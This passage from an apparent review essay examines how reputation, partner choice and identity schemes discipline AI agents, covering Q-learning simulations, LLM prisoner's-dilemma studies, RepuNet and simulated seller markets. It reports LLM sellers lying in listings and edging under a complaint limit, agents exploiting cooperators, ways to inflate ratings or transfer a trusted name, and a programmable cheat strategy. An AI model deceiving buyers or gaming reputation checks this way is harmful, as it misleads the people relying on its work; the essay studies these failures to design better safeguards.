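where r is its current rating on a scale from 0 to 1. For the same excess of complaints, a seller with a perfect rating loses about 1.6 times as much as one with a rating of 0.5. The reason is that buyers scrutinize a trusted seller less, so each of its lies produces fewer complaints.

Yang and colleagues tried this in a simulated market where language models wrote product listings. Honest sellers kept all their sales, compared with 91% under a penalty proportional to all complaints and 96% under a standard score of the kind Cairn builds on. A perfectly calculating liar could stay just below the 7.5% limit, but did little harm. When the researchers told language models to try staying below the limit, the models lied far too much and lost their ratings.

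The penalty limited lying sellers' sales, but by itself it barely changed what they wrote. They lied much less only when the software also prompted them, after each fall in their rating, to reconsider what might have caused it. When they remembered this lesson, the false share of the claims they added fell by about 60 percentage points for the two models that lied most, and by 17 and 34 points for the other two. All four models, including GPT-4.1-mini, are far behind those of late 2026, which may not need such a prompt.

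### Does the record describe the agent behind the name?

An agent can change even though its name is genuine and every rating is honest. Operators routinely replace an agent's language model but keep its instructions and memory. Kang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition*, tested whether the agent then behaves as before. They gave three models the same description of a rule-abiding assistant and the same memories of resisting pressure, then conducted 5,760 runs in which someone pressed the models to break a rule.

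Some replacements changed how often the agent followed the rules, and others made no measurable difference. Every model promised full compliance beforehand, so a buyer couldn't have detected the change by asking.

*Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* (2026) would count such an agent as the same one, because it defines an agent's identity by its lasting memory and code and treats the model as a replaceable part. This definition may suit an owner who wants unfinished work to continue, but a buyer cares whether old ratings still predict the quality of the next file. Cairn helps here because ratings of the previous model lose half their weight in three days. An operator can also sell a well-rated name to someone who did none of the work, because an ERC-8004 identity is a transferable token.

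Easy tasks can inflate a record without any false rating. Suppose a seller corrects the dates in fifty tiny files in one day, earns fifty perfect ratings, and then skimps on a $1,000 migration. Its Cairn score falls only from 0.95 to 0.94, because Cairn weights a rating by how directly the rater used the service and not by what was at stake. Tomašev and colleagues' delegation framework distinguishes tasks by complexity, by the consequences of failure and by how easily someone can verify the result. A buyer that wants a database moved should look for ratings of similar jobs. Cairn lets buyers search by task, but its overall score combines ratings for all kinds of jobs.

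If copies of an agent have separate records, the operator can cheat through one copy and keep the others' records clean. A shared record strengthens the threat of lost business, because any copy's misconduct hurts all of them. But the operator can then hide occasional cheating among many good ratings, for example by botching only the files of buyers that seldom check. Copies with different instructions or memories may also behave differently, which makes one copy's ratings less useful for predicting how another will act.

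### Identity schemes and the need for a central issuer

Several ways of identifying an agent were in use by 2026. Under Google's Agent-to-Agent protocol, agents publish cards that other agents use to find and contact them. Decentralized Identifiers, a web standard, let whoever controls a name prove it, and ordinary web certificates do the same for a domain. ERC-8004 adds a public place for feedback. None of these prevents one operator from having many names. Platforms that check business documents or payment details come closer to preventing this, and *Tempting the Agent* notes that they can exclude a cheat and make it hard for the cheat to return.

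Friedman and Resnick propose a way to limit names without revealing who holds them. An issuer gives each person one name per market and never replaces it. The applicant seals a chosen name in an envelope with a sheet of carbon paper. The issuer checks the applicant's identity and signs the outside, and the carbon paper copies the signature onto the paper inside, so the issuer certifies the name without seeing it. Encryption can reproduce each of these steps. Buyers can trust a newcomer with such a name because it can't cheat and then return under another.

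This needs a central issuer, but enforcement can remain decentralized in the sense used here. The issuer confirms only that a name is its holder's first, and buyers still judge the work and decide whom to leave. Cairn, a hosted service, requires a key from anyone who submits ratings but also leaves the final choice to the agents. A platform that lowers ratings by its own formula, or an arbiter that confiscates deposits, imposes the punishment itself.

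An issuer can still do harm, since an agent it wrongly turns away may find no partners. The issuer must also decide who is entitled to a name. Limiting each agent to one name would not help when an operator can start a thousand agents, so the limit has to apply to the person or company behind them. A company that can cheaply set up subsidiaries could still get a new name for each one.

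## Do reinforcement learners discover partner choice by themselves?

In the simulations described so far, agents got their strategies from researchers, from random mutation or by copying more successful neighbors. A reinforcement learner develops its own strategy by trying different actions and repeating those that earn more reward. It starts with no concept of cheating. If such learners come to keep good partners and drop bad ones, nobody has to program this behavior.

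### Why learners defect against random partners

Most of the studies use Q-learning, one of the simplest methods of reinforcement learning. For each action in each situation it can recognize, a Q-learning agent stores an estimate of the total reward that will follow. After acting, the agent moves the estimate a small step toward the reward it got plus the reward it expects later. With a learning rate of 0.05, for example, a total of 30 moves an estimate of 20 up to 20.5. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but it sometimes tries another in case that one has become better.

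If these agents play the prisoner's dilemma with a new random partner every round, and no partner knows what they did before, each game is a single encounter in which defection always earns a higher reward. All the agents learn this at about the same time, and cooperation disappears.

Learners with a permanent partner can do better if they remember the last round, because they can then retaliate. *Intrinsic fluctuations of reinforcement learning promote cooperation* (2022) finds that when its model averages out the randomness of learning, at most 40–50% of starting points lead to lasting cooperation between two such learners. With the randomness left in, they reach lasting cooperation in 80–100% of trials.

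### Choosing partners by their last move

In *Partner Selection for the Emergence of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems*, Anastassacos, Hailes and Musolesi (2019) let learners pick their partners. In each round, every agent saw the last move of every other agent and chose one to play with. The chosen agent could not refuse to play, but it could defect. The payoffs were those of the data-cleaning trade with 1 added to each. Two cooperators received 3 each, two defectors received 1 each, and an agent that defected against a cooperator received 4 while the cooperator received 0.

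Cooperation became stable after about 15,000 episodes, each a series of rounds followed by a learning update. At first the agents chose partners almost blindly, so defection earned the most reward, as it does under random matching. After about 2,500 episodes, they had learned to pick partners that had just cooperated and to defect against them. From about 5,000 episodes, they increasingly defected against partners that had just defected, which made exploitation less rewarding. By 10,000 episodes, 90% of chosen partners had cooperated in their last game, and mutual cooperation had become the most common outcome.

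During the exploitative phase, cooperators survived partly because others chose them so often. Each extra game gave them another chance to earn something, and a cooperator that was cheated received 0, whereas in the data-cleaning trade it would lose 1. Adding 1 to every payoff makes no difference when all agents play equally often, but here it rewards agents for being chosen more often. Without that reward, cooperation might have developed more slowly or not at all.

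Like Roberts's simulated donors, Tit-for-Tat agents damaged their own records when they punished a cheat by refusing to cooperate, so others were less likely to choose them in the next round. Agents that always cooperated avoided this penalty and earned the most, while relying on the Tit-for-Tat agents to restrain the cheats.

The outcome also depended on how often agents tried random actions. Agents that did so more often went through the phases faster but cooperated less at the end. When they did so too rarely, they failed to reach a cooperative outcome even in twice as many episodes.

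Dasgupta and Musolesi (2023), in *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation*, point out that an agent judged only by its last move could cooperate once to win a partner and then exploit it. In their simulations, learners could punish others by reducing their reward. Punishing one's own partner raised cooperation, and it worked better when combined with partner selection and reputation. Cooperation rose highest and fastest when third parties could punish too, but populations that punished only their own partners earned more in total, presumably because they lost less to punishment.

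### Learning when to leave

Most buyers can't pick just anyone they like. In *Learning Partner Selection Rules that Sustain Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*, Leung and Turrini (2024) limited partner choice for 20 learners to staying with their current partner or returning to a matching pool. Two cooperators each received a payoff of 3, and two defectors each received 1. An agent that defected against a cooperator received 5, and the cooperator received 0. Agents could still see a new partner's last move, even if it was against someone else.

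In the first 500 episodes, each 20 rounds long, the agents learned to defect and changed partners most of the time. Over the next few thousand episodes, they began to stay with cooperators, and some stayed whatever their partner did. By about episode 20,000, Out-for-Tat was the most common leaving rule, and mutual cooperation had just overtaken mutual defection. Nearly 80% of agents were cooperating by episode 100,000, and about 85% by episode 200,000.

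Agents learned Out-for-Tat before Tit-for-Tat because Out-for-Tat benefits agents whether they cooperate or defect. Even a defector gains by keeping a cooperative partner, and an agent loses little by leaving a defector when the replacement can hardly be worse. Once enough agents follow Out-for-Tat, cooperators find each other and stay together, which makes learning to cooperate worthwhile.

Leung and Turrini also ran a version in which every agent had to follow Out-for-Tat. Cooperation grew sooner than when agents worked out the rule for themselves, but it ended at a similar level, a little over 80%.

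### Do agents have to unlearn loyalty?

*To Promote Full Cooperation in Social Dilemmas, Agents Need to Unlearn Loyalty* (Leung, Lenaerts and Turrini, 2024) studies the same question in a network of 1,000 agents with about 30 links each. The agents learned only when to keep or cut a link. They copied their strategies from neighbors with higher payoffs, as in the simulations by Santos, Pacheco and Lenaerts. In the hardest game, b was 2 and c was 1.

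More than 90% of agents learned Out-for-Tat within the first 200,000 of a million steps, regardless of how fast they could change links. Cooperation spread to everyone when agents could change links quickly compared with how often they copied their neighbors. Otherwise, defection spread despite Out-for-Tat, and some agents switched to keeping every link they had, which is the "loyalty" in the paper's title.

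Leung and colleagues suggest that agents stay loyal because, when most of the population defects, a replacement will probably be a defector too. But in their model, an agent never earns less by leaving a defector than by staying. Two defectors earn 0 from each other, and a defector that leaves earns at least 0. More likely, the agents stopped leaving because it no longer brought any noticeable gain. Loyalty would then be mostly a result of widespread defection, and the order advised in the paper's title would be wrong. Leung and colleagues conclude, more cautiously than the title, that the leaving rule and cooperation develop together.

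In *Co-Learning of Strategy and Structure Achieves Full Cooperation in Complex Networks* (Fan et al., 2025), agents learn both how to play and which links to change, and they can still reach full cooperation. The speed of strategy changes relative to link changes also mattered. *Q-Learning–Driven Adaptive Rewiring for Cooperative Control in Heterogeneous Networks* (2025) cites earlier work in which even very simple learning rules produced more stable cooperation than fixed rules for changing links.

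### Strangers with no record

In all these studies, an agent knew something about a partner it had never met. *Defection at First Sight* (Russell, Leung and Turrini, 2026) removed this information. It again used 20 Q-learning agents, 20-round episodes and payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. After each game, either partner could leave, and agents without a partner were randomly rematched. Agents did not recognize former partners when they met again.

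Each agent learned one set of rules for its first game with a partner and another for all later games with that partner. In the first game it could only cooperate or defect. After that it could respond to the partner's last move, both in how it played and in whether it stayed. The agents went through five phases:

| Episodes | First game with a partner | Later games with the same partner |
|---|---|---|
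| Up to 100 | Agents learn to defect, and many then stay | Defection and Tit-for-Tat begin to spread, and most agents leave |
| 100 to 10,000 | Defection continues | Defection grows, and some agents learn Out-for-Tat |
| 10,000 to 100,000 | Defection continues, and most agents stay | Out-for-Tat becomes the most common leaving rule |
| 100,000 to 1 million | Little change | Unconditional cooperation and Tit-for-Tat replace defection |
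| After 1 million | Most agents defect and then stay | Most agents cooperate, and either always stay or leave only defectors |

Agents had reason to stay, as they did, with a partner that had just defected, because any new partner would also defect in its first game, while the current one might cooperate in the next. Some agents learned to stay with a partner that had defected and leave one that had cooperated. They took the payoff of 5 for defecting against a cooperator, then left, which avoided retaliation and gave them a chance of meeting another new partner that would cooperate.

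Cooperation reached about 75% after 5 million episodes and stayed there. When Russell and colleagues rematched all agents at random after every game, the agents quickly learned to defect.

About a quarter of agents were still changing partners each round. If nearly all of these agents defect against their new partners, cooperation cannot be much higher than 75%. Most lasting partnerships must therefore have been cooperative. In the run that Russell and colleagues examine in detail, the cooperators had all found each other by then, and the few remaining defectors could exploit only one another. Much of the switching may have come from these defectors, which would fit the earlier example of a pool full of unreliable agents.

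The agents had discovered the trust-building phase that economists derived for games in which cheats can leave, but their version lasted only one round. Russell and colleagues acknowledge that, in theory, such a short opening allows no cooperative equilibrium in this game. A cheat could earn 1 in the opening round, take 5 in the second and leave, for an average of 3 per round. Steady cooperation also pays 3 per round, but its own opening round brings the average slightly below that.

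The remaining defectors probably account for the difference. If half the agents in the pool also defect in the second round, the cheat's average falls from 3 to 2. In Ghosh and Ray's model, habitual cheats similarly made it risky to start again.

### More strategies, less cooperation

Russell and colleagues then let agents learn separate rules for the first game, the second game and all later ones. Most agents defected in the first two games and cooperated from the third. This pattern deters cheating more strongly, because a cheat that has to wait two rounds for a payoff of 5 averages only 2.33 per round. Yet mutual cooperation reached only about 60%, even after 10 million episodes.

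Russell and colleagues blame the larger number of possible strategies. With more rules to learn and partners changing often, agents had trouble telling which behavior led to stable partnerships and which invited exploitation. The longer opening probably also contributed. If a fifth of agents started a new partnership each round and defected twice, cooperation could not exceed 60%, even if every partnership lasted and all agents cooperated from then on. The experiment does not separate the two causes, and Russell and colleagues say more tests are needed to see whether other settings would restore the higher level.

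This result matters for more capable agents, which can make their behavior depend on far more than the length of a partnership and a partner's last move. Having more strategies to choose from may not help them cooperate. But the result comes from one comparison in one game, and Q-learning has to try out each new rule separately. A better learner might apply what it learned in the second game to the third.

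### One witness per game

Leung, Turrini and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Cooperate with Minimal Observability*, tested how much learners need to see of each other. They used the earlier design in which agents pick a partner who cannot refuse, with 30 agents and the same payoffs as Anastassacos and colleagues, but each agent remembered only what others had last done to it.

Mutual cooperation stayed below 20% when only the choosing agent used the game to update its view of whom to pick, and rose above 40% when the chosen agent did too. Leung and colleagues then added one randomly selected observer to each game, who remembered both players' moves and told nobody. Cooperation rose above 90% after about 17,000 episodes. A game without an observer creates two memories, one for each player. The observer adds two more, so doubling the agents' information was enough to make a mostly uncooperative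 population cooperate.

In another test, agents had some chance of seeing everyone's last move instead of relying on their own experience. A 30% chance was enough to produce about 85% mutual cooperation. An incomplete record can therefore produce most of the cooperation that a complete one does, at least if it is accurate.

The failure without observers seems to contradict *Defection at First Sight*, whose agents knew even less about strangers and still reached 75%. One difference is that those agents could leave, whereas in the 2026 experiment with observers, a cheat could keep picking victims who had no right to refuse. Defectors in the experiment by Shirado and colleagues similarly kept attaching themselves to cooperators. Training time may also matter, because agents in *Defection at First Sight* were still mostly defecting after 17,000 episodes.

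### Why the agents have to differ

Simulations can show that cooperation develops, but not exactly which conditions it needs. In *The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection*, Russell, Leung and Turrini (2026) work out these conditions mathematically for policy-gradient learners, which directly raise the probability of actions that high rewards follow instead of keeping a list of estimates. Each agent has the same probability of cooperating with every partner, so it cannot retaliate. The researchers impose the rule for leaving a partner.

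Consider an episode of two rounds under Out-for-Tat, with b and c as before. Cooperating in both rounds costs 2c. The benefit comes from cooperating in the first round, which lets an agent keep a partner that also cooperated. Such a partner is more likely than a random one to cooperate again. On average this is worth b times the variance of the agents' cooperation probabilities, a measure of how much they differ. Learning therefore pushes agents toward cooperation if

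b × variance > 2c.

If every agent cooperates half the time, the variance is 0. A partner that has just cooperated is then no more likely to cooperate next time than a stranger, so there is no reason to keep it. If half the agents cooperate 90% of the time and the others 10%, the variance is 0.16. With b = 3 and c = 0.1, the values in the paper's simulations, the benefit is 0.48 and the cost is 0.2, so cooperation grows.

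The condition is hard to meet when episodes are this short. The variance of a probability can't exceed 0.25, so b must be more than 8c. (The paper mentions only that b must exceed 4c, but its formula implies the stricter limit.) The data-cleaning trade, where b is 3c, would not meet it. Longer episodes make the condition easier to meet, because there is more time to benefit from a good partner.

Russell and colleagues prove that these learners never reach full cooperation under Out-for-Tat if the randomness of learning averages out. As the agents become more alike, a good partner differs less from the others, and eventually an agent gains less from keeping one than it gives up by cooperating. If all agents always stay, or always switch, the whole population ends up defecting.

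The opposite of Out-for-Tat, under which partners stay together only if both defect, gives the same condition for two rounds. Under this rule, an agent that defects risks being stuck with another defector, while one that cooperates is sure to get a new partner. Both rules work because an agent's behavior affects whom it meets next.

Luck in learning can create the necessary differences. In simulations with 1,000 agents that all started out cooperating half the time, a low learning rate led to defection. With a higher rate, early luck pushed agents further apart, and a group of cooperators formed. Randomness has a similar effect in Russell and colleagues' model of imitation on fast-changing networks. All agents in that model end up with the same level of cooperation if there is no randomness, but when there is and b is at least 3c, their levels settle into a stable spread centered near 80%.

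Partner choice needs partners to differ, which could be a problem among AI agents that run on the same model. If they are all about equally reliable, a buyer gains little by keeping one that did good work, because the next would probably do just as well. The threat of leaving then depends on other things, such as a slow start with each new partner.

### How much would carry over to real agents?

The strongest evidence in these studies is the comparison with random matching. The same kind of learners, playing for the same payoffs, cooperated when they could choose or leave partners and defected when they couldn't. Nobody rewarded them for cooperating or, in the simulations where they learned both how to play and when to leave, told them to avoid defectors.

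The conditions were favorable in other ways, though. Leung and Turrini searched for a learning rate that worked well, and the experiment with observers also used tuned settings. Agents always saw their partner's move correctly, whereas a buyer of clean data may overlook a third of the remaining duplicates. Agents sometimes defected while trying out actions, but Leung and Turrini left tests of mistakes that continue after learning has settled for later work. Most populations in which agents learned both skills from scratch were small. Leung and Turrini got practically the same results with 40 and 60 agents as with 20, but a market could have thousands.

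None of the simulations included an agent designed to exploit the others. Suppose a cheat joins Leung and Turrini's population after the population has learned to cooperate. The cheat defects whenever its last move was cooperative, earning 5, and then cooperates once so that its last move is cooperative again. In the cooperative round it gets 0 from a Tit-for-Tat partner but 3 from one that always cooperates. If more than a third of its partners always cooperate, it averages more over the two rounds than the 3 per round from mutual cooperation. The learners could not have discovered this strategy, because their rules depended on the partner's last move but not their own, but an operator could program it in a few lines of code.

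Learning also took five million episodes of 20 rounds, or 100 million games for each agent. A buyer that sends out one batch of records a week would need almost two million years to play that many. Agents that learn this way would have to train in simulation, against partners that may behave differently from the ones they meet later. Language-model agents have a head start, since the text they are trained on is full of advice about whom to trust.

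## Do language-model agents keep good partners and drop bad ones?

A Q-learning agent starts with no knowledge of the task and changes its behavior with every reward. A language-model agent has usually finished training before it meets its first partner, and after that it adapts only to the text in its context, such as its principal's instructions and a log of earlier rounds. It therefore starts with habits from training, which a single sentence in those instructions can change.

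### Habits and instructions

In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026), groups of agents running on the same model decided, without communicating, how much to contribute to a common fund. Claude agents cooperated 100% of the time, GPT-4o agents 99.7%, Gemini agents 96%, DeepSeek agents 64%, Grok agents 16% and Qwen agents never. All the agents faced the same incentives, so the differences must come from the models.

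*Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues, 2026) also found large differences between nine open-weight models playing a prisoner's dilemma with their neighbors on a grid. But agents running on the same model behaved much more alike than people do. Individual cooperation rates had a standard deviation of 7 percentage points among agents running on a Llama 4 model, compared with 17 among people who had played the same game. As the last section explained, keeping a good partner helps only if partners differ, so a buyer may gain more by choosing between models than between agents that share one.

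Instructions can override these habits. In *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026) added one-sentence instructions to the description of a repeated prisoner's dilemma. "Exploit the other agent as much as possible" made all five models defect almost all the time, while "Be a saint" made four of them cooperate unconditionally.

Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o nearly always defected when given a more ordinary goal, "Maximize your own number of points", even though the prompt said the game would last several rounds. With the same goal, GPT-5 and Llama 3.3 still cooperated with partners that cooperated. An operator that tells its agent only to make as much money as possible could therefore get one that cheats even when cheating loses it a valuable partner.

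### How do models respond to defection?

Pal and colleagues asked each model 50 times, with no sentence added to the prompt, what it would do after each possible outcome of the previous round. They called the two actions L and R so that the models would be less likely to recognize the game. The payoffs were 5, 3, 1 and 0, as in Leung and Turrini's simulations.

| Model | Cooperated after its partner cheated it | Cooperated after it cheated its partner |
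|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0% | 2% |
| GPT-4o | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5 | 0% | 54% |
| Llama 3.3 | 26% | 98% |

Four of the five models always defected after being cheated, but they differed in how often they went back to cooperating after a round in which both sides had defected. Claude always did, Llama did 56% of the time, Gemini 42%, and GPT-4o never.

Claude's rule does poorly against a partner that always defects. Claude cooperates, gets cheated, defects once and then cooperates again, so it averages 0.5 per round. The defector earns 5, 1, 5, 1 and so on, which averages 3, the same as an honest partner earns. If the game may end at any time, the defector does better than an honest partner because it gets the 5 first.

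In the data-cleaning trade, the same rule would deter a cheat only if δ were at least one half, compared with one third under Tit-for-Tat. An agent this forgiving would benefit greatly from being able to leave, but the experiment didn't allow it. The experiment also showed the models only the last round. When Pal and colleagues showed them two rounds, Claude retaliated for longer, defecting even after a round of mutual cooperation if its partner had cheated it in the round before that.

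Smaller models do not always cooperate less after being cheated. *SODE* (Jung, Oh and colleagues, 2026) tested five open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters against partners that followed generous or exploitative strategies. The three reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, were on average 49 percentage points less likely to cooperate after being cheated than after mutual cooperation. Of the two ordinary models, Gemma 3 was 14 points less likely to cooperate after being cheated, but Llama 3.1 was 28 points more likely.

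The reasoning models sometimes defected for a bad reason. Qwen3 would calculate the expected payoff for the current round alone, where defection always gives the higher payoff. When reminded that the best move in one round may not give the highest total score, it distinguished much better between generous and exploitative partners. The same reminder did not help Llama 3.1.

All these models are well behind those of late 2026. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) tested some newer ones by having them produce strategies with an aggressive, cooperative or neutral attitude. The neutral strategies show what a model does without encouragement in either direction:

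| Model | Neutral strategy cooperated with another neutral one | Neutral strategy cooperated with an aggressive one | Aggressive one cooperated in return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.6 | 100% | 28.7% | 28.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.9% | 63.0% | 62.9% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 88.3% | 2.4% | 2.3% |

The neutral strategies cooperated almost exactly as often as their aggressive opponents did, as Tit-for-Tat would. These models can therefore produce strategies that withhold cooperation from bad partners. But these players could not leave their partners either, so the result does not show whether the models would leave bad ones.

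### Does the prospect of losing a partner matter to them?

The threat of leaving deters only agents whose behavior depends on what they expect to gain later. Pal and colleagues tested for this dependence by telling the models the probability, δ, of another round. As δ fell from 0.99 to 0.5, Gemini cooperated less in the first round and after mutual cooperation, and GPT-5 forgave less. Claude and Llama did not change their strategies. When the models knew that a game would last exactly ten rounds, only GPT-5 defected in the last one, when nobody could punish it anymore.

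A buyer can benefit from a seller that stays honest in the last round, but that honesty comes from habit, so the buyer's threat to leave adds little to it. The threat matters more for a model with worse habits or a greedier operator, though such an agent might ignore it too.

Evidence from smaller models is no more encouraging. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (Gao and Raffo, 2026) compared five of them with people who had played 100 rounds with either a fixed partner or changing ones. People cooperated 56.1% of the time with a fixed partner and 28.5% with changing ones. Qwen 2.5 cooperated in every round in both conditions. With changing partners, Gemma's cooperation rate fell only from 93% to 88%, and Phi's rose from 28% to 50%. This evidence is weak, partly because the models' opponents had a memory only in the fixed-partner condition.

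Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues made a similar comparison in their larger simulations. When neighbors changed at random every round, people cooperated about 8 percentage points less in both types of network. The Llama 4 agents cooperated 5 points less on the grid but 5 points more in a network where some agents had many more neighbors than others.

Jung and colleagues found a small effect that looks more like deterrence. They told models either that future opponents would see their choice or that it would stay anonymous. Visibility raised cooperation by 12 percentage points in the reasoning models and 4 in the others. No future opponents existed, so the models were responding only to the description.

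### RepuNet

The best-known test of partner choice among language-model agents is RepuNet, a reputation system that Ren, Fu and colleagues (2026) present in *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs*. (MASs are multi-agent systems.) Twenty agents start without any links to each other. A link from one agent to another means that the first is willing to deal with the second again. After two agents interact, the model behind each of them carries out these steps:

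1. It writes a short description of the partner's reputation, with a score from −1 to 1, based on what just happened and on any earlier description.
2. It writes or updates a description of the agent's own reputation in the same way.
3. It decides whether to create, keep or cut the link to the partner.
4. It decides whether to gossip about the partner, and to whom.

An agent that hears gossip first judges how credible it is, considering the gossiper's reputation and how reliable earlier gossip has been. It then updates its view of the agent being discussed. It can cut an existing link because of gossip but cannot form one with an agent it has never met.

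Ren and colleagues tried the system in three situations. The first was a prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs that Pal and colleagues used. In the second, residents decided whether to join a program that reduces electricity use, which helps everyone but inconveniences those who join. They could reconsider after every five rounds of conversations.

In the third, one agent proposed how to divide the proceeds of an investment. If the investor accepted, its money doubled, and the agent that had made the proposal could either keep its promise or take more than agreed. The researchers ran each situation five times with GPT-4o mini and averaged cooperation over the last five rounds:

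| | Prisoner's dilemma | Electricity program | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 93% | 85% | 98% |
| Without gossip | 90% | 81% | 96% |
| With gossip but no reputations | 46% | 29% | 26% |
| Without either | 9% | 19% | 17% |

The prisoner's dilemma gave similar results with other models. Cooperation rose from 10% to 95% with Qwen3 Plus and from 25% to 95% with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

In the RepuNet runs that Ren and colleagues illustrate, one for each situation, agents with good reputations formed dense clusters and left defectors with few or no links. Without RepuNet, agents in the electricity program linked to almost anyone, and the investors' network formed loose clusters that later fell apart.

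Removing gossip lowered cooperation by only 2 to 4 percentage points. With 20 agents in the group, most agents had probably dealt with each other directly before long. Gossip would matter more in a large market, where a buyer rarely meets the same seller twice.

About 90% of the gossip in the electricity program was positive, whereas people, according to Ren and colleagues, prefer to pass on bad news. But by the end of those runs 85% of agents were taking part in the program, so there was little bad behavior to report. A better test would compare how often agents gossip after good and bad experiences. If they do keep quiet about bad experiences, gossip will do little to warn buyers about careless sellers.

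### Was it the reputations or the right to leave?

RepuNet's results look like strong support for partner choice, but the comparison leaves out half of what would be needed to show what leaving contributes. For the prisoner's dilemma, the possible combinations are:

| | Agents can change their links | Agents cannot change their links |
|---|---|---|
| **With RepuNet** | 93% | Not tested |
| **Without RepuNet** | 9% | Not tested |

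Cooperation collapsed among agents without RepuNet even though they could still form and drop links, so being able to leave was not enough to sustain it. Reputations made a large difference, but they might have done so even among agents with fixed partners, since an agent that remembers a partner's defection can defect in return.

The agents' assigned personalities cannot explain the gap either. According to the longer 2025 version of the paper, Ren and colleagues described ten agents as self-interested and ten as altruistic, both with and without RepuNet. When 93% of all moves were cooperative, the self-interested agents must have cooperated at least 86% of the time, even if they made every defection. When only 9% were cooperative, the altruists cooperated at most 18% of the time. Both groups evidently behaved very differently from their descriptions.

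The wording of the reputation prompts could explain part of the gap. These prompts tell the model to judge other agents' trustworthiness, competence and "pro-sociality", defined as an inclination to help and cooperate, and to judge the agent's own reputation by the same standards. Only agents with RepuNet therefore read repeatedly that cooperation is good. Pal and colleagues made their models more cooperative with a single sentence, such as "Think about fair outcomes".

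Researchers could separate the effects by having agents write the same descriptions but never use them to choose partners. In *CoopEval*, reputation also looked weaker than repeated play with the same partner.

### Experiments in which agents could leave

In *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents* (Tonini and Galke, 2025), six agents running on the same model played a series of repeated prisoner's dilemma matches. After any round, either player could end the match and move on to its next opponent. Each agent had a limited total number of rounds, too few to play every match to its maximum length. The researchers used three small open models and called the actions "action_a" and "action_b".

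Tonini and Galke found that when each agent played only for itself, Qwen3 cooperated 22% of the time, Phi-4 21% and Cogito 50%. They then divided the agents into two teams. Each agent played with both teammates and rivals, and aimed for a high team score as well as a high personal score. Cooperation rose to 32% for Qwen3 and 43% for Phi-4, mostly because teammates cooperated more with each other. For Cogito it rose only to 55%.

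Agents could leave in every condition, so these figures cannot isolate the effect of being able to leave. Tonini and Galke also do not report how often agents left or whether they left after being cheated. But cooperation was low among agents playing for themselves, so being able to leave did not make these models cooperate reliably.

The right to leave was of little use in the tournament, though. Each pair played only one match, so an agent that left a cheat could not return to an earlier partner that had treated it well. The prompt also told agents to aim for the highest personal score, which makes the other players rivals. In the experiment by Pal and colleagues, telling models to outscore the other agent made four of the five always defect.

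*Social Behavior Among Autonomous AI* (Fardnia, Seyedin and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment closer to those in which people choose their neighbors. Eight agents played 16 rounds in a network. To cooperate, an agent paid 5 cents for each of its neighbors, and each neighbor received 10. After each round, the software picked either a neighbor that an agent could keep or remove, or a non-neighbor that the agent could add. The researchers prompted agents to base this decision on the other agent's last action.

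In groups with two agents from each of four small models, Mistral cooperated at least 94% of the time and Llama 3 at least 87%. Phi-3 cooperated only 28% to 37% of the time, depending on the initial network. A cooperative agent that kept a link to Phi-3 therefore lost money, paying 5 cents per round and getting back less than 4 on average.

The other agents did not cut Phi-3 off. If all six had done so, the average number of links per agent could not have exceeded 4, even with every other pair connected. The average ended at 5, 5.75 or 6.5, depending on the initial network. The agents may have had too few chances to remove Phi-3, but in all three networks they had more links at the end than at the start. Wang and colleagues' human players also tolerated defectors in the original version of their game.

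The risk of losing partners does not seem to have made Phi-3 more cooperative either. It cooperated slightly less in mixed groups than in all-Phi-3 groups, even though it had better partners to lose in the mixed groups.

Agents did respond to bad partners in some groups. Groups of only Gemma 3 agents, which often defected, lost links over time, while groups of only Mistral or only Llama 3 agents gained them. Surprisingly, telling agents to maximize their own wealth raised cooperation from 65% to 89%, almost as much as telling them to maximize society's wealth. In the experiment by Pal and colleagues, a similar self-interested instruction made three of the five models defect nearly all the time.

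Fardnia and colleagues had no comparison group with fixed links, so their experiment cannot show whether the freedom to change partners raised cooperation. As of late 2026, no known experiment with frontier models had varied only the right to leave. The obvious way to run one is to repeat Wilson and Wu's experiment with models instead of people, letting some pairs but not others leave for a fixed payoff w and keeping the instructions otherwise the same.

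## Does choice discipline sellers in markets run by AI agents?

The experiments in the last section mostly used games from research on cooperation. A market adds prices, so a buyer may pick a bad seller because its prices are low. By late 2026 researchers had built several markets in which language models traded with each other, and some give evidence on whether buyers' freedom to go elsewhere keeps sellers honest.

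### Services that a buyer cannot judge

Buyers have the least information to guide their choice of seller when the product is a credence good, a service whose quality they cannot judge even afterwards. After a repair, a driver can tell that the car runs, but not whether it needed a new gearbox. In the data-cleaning trade, a seller might charge for checking every record by hand when it only ran a simple script.

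*LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026) simulates a market of this kind with GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model from November 2025. Each market has four sellers and four buyers and lasts 16 rounds. In every round, each buyer has either a small or a big problem, with equal probability, and doesn't know which. Sellers can provide a cheap treatment, which costs them 2 and solves only small problems, or an expensive one, which costs them 6 and solves both kinds. The buyer gains 10 if its problem is solved.

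Each seller posts two prices, one for each treatment. Each buyer sees all the prices and either picks a seller or stays out of the market and earns 1.6. A buyer that picks a seller has to accept whatever treatment the seller gives and pay whichever of the two prices the seller charges.

The seller can give the cheap treatment for a big problem, give the expensive one for a small problem, or give the cheap one and charge for the expensive one. Buyers learn only their own payoff, so they can detect the first kind of fraud, because their problem remains, but not the other two.

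Erlei and Meub ran 15 markets under each set of conditions. With reputation on, sellers kept the same numbered labels throughout, so a buyer could recognize a seller that had failed it. With reputation off, the labels changed at random. Buyers never learned how a seller had treated other buyers.

The sellers' instructions also varied. Some sellers had no stated objective, while others were told to maximize their own payoff, to care only about fairness between themselves and the buyer, or to maximize the total payoff of both.

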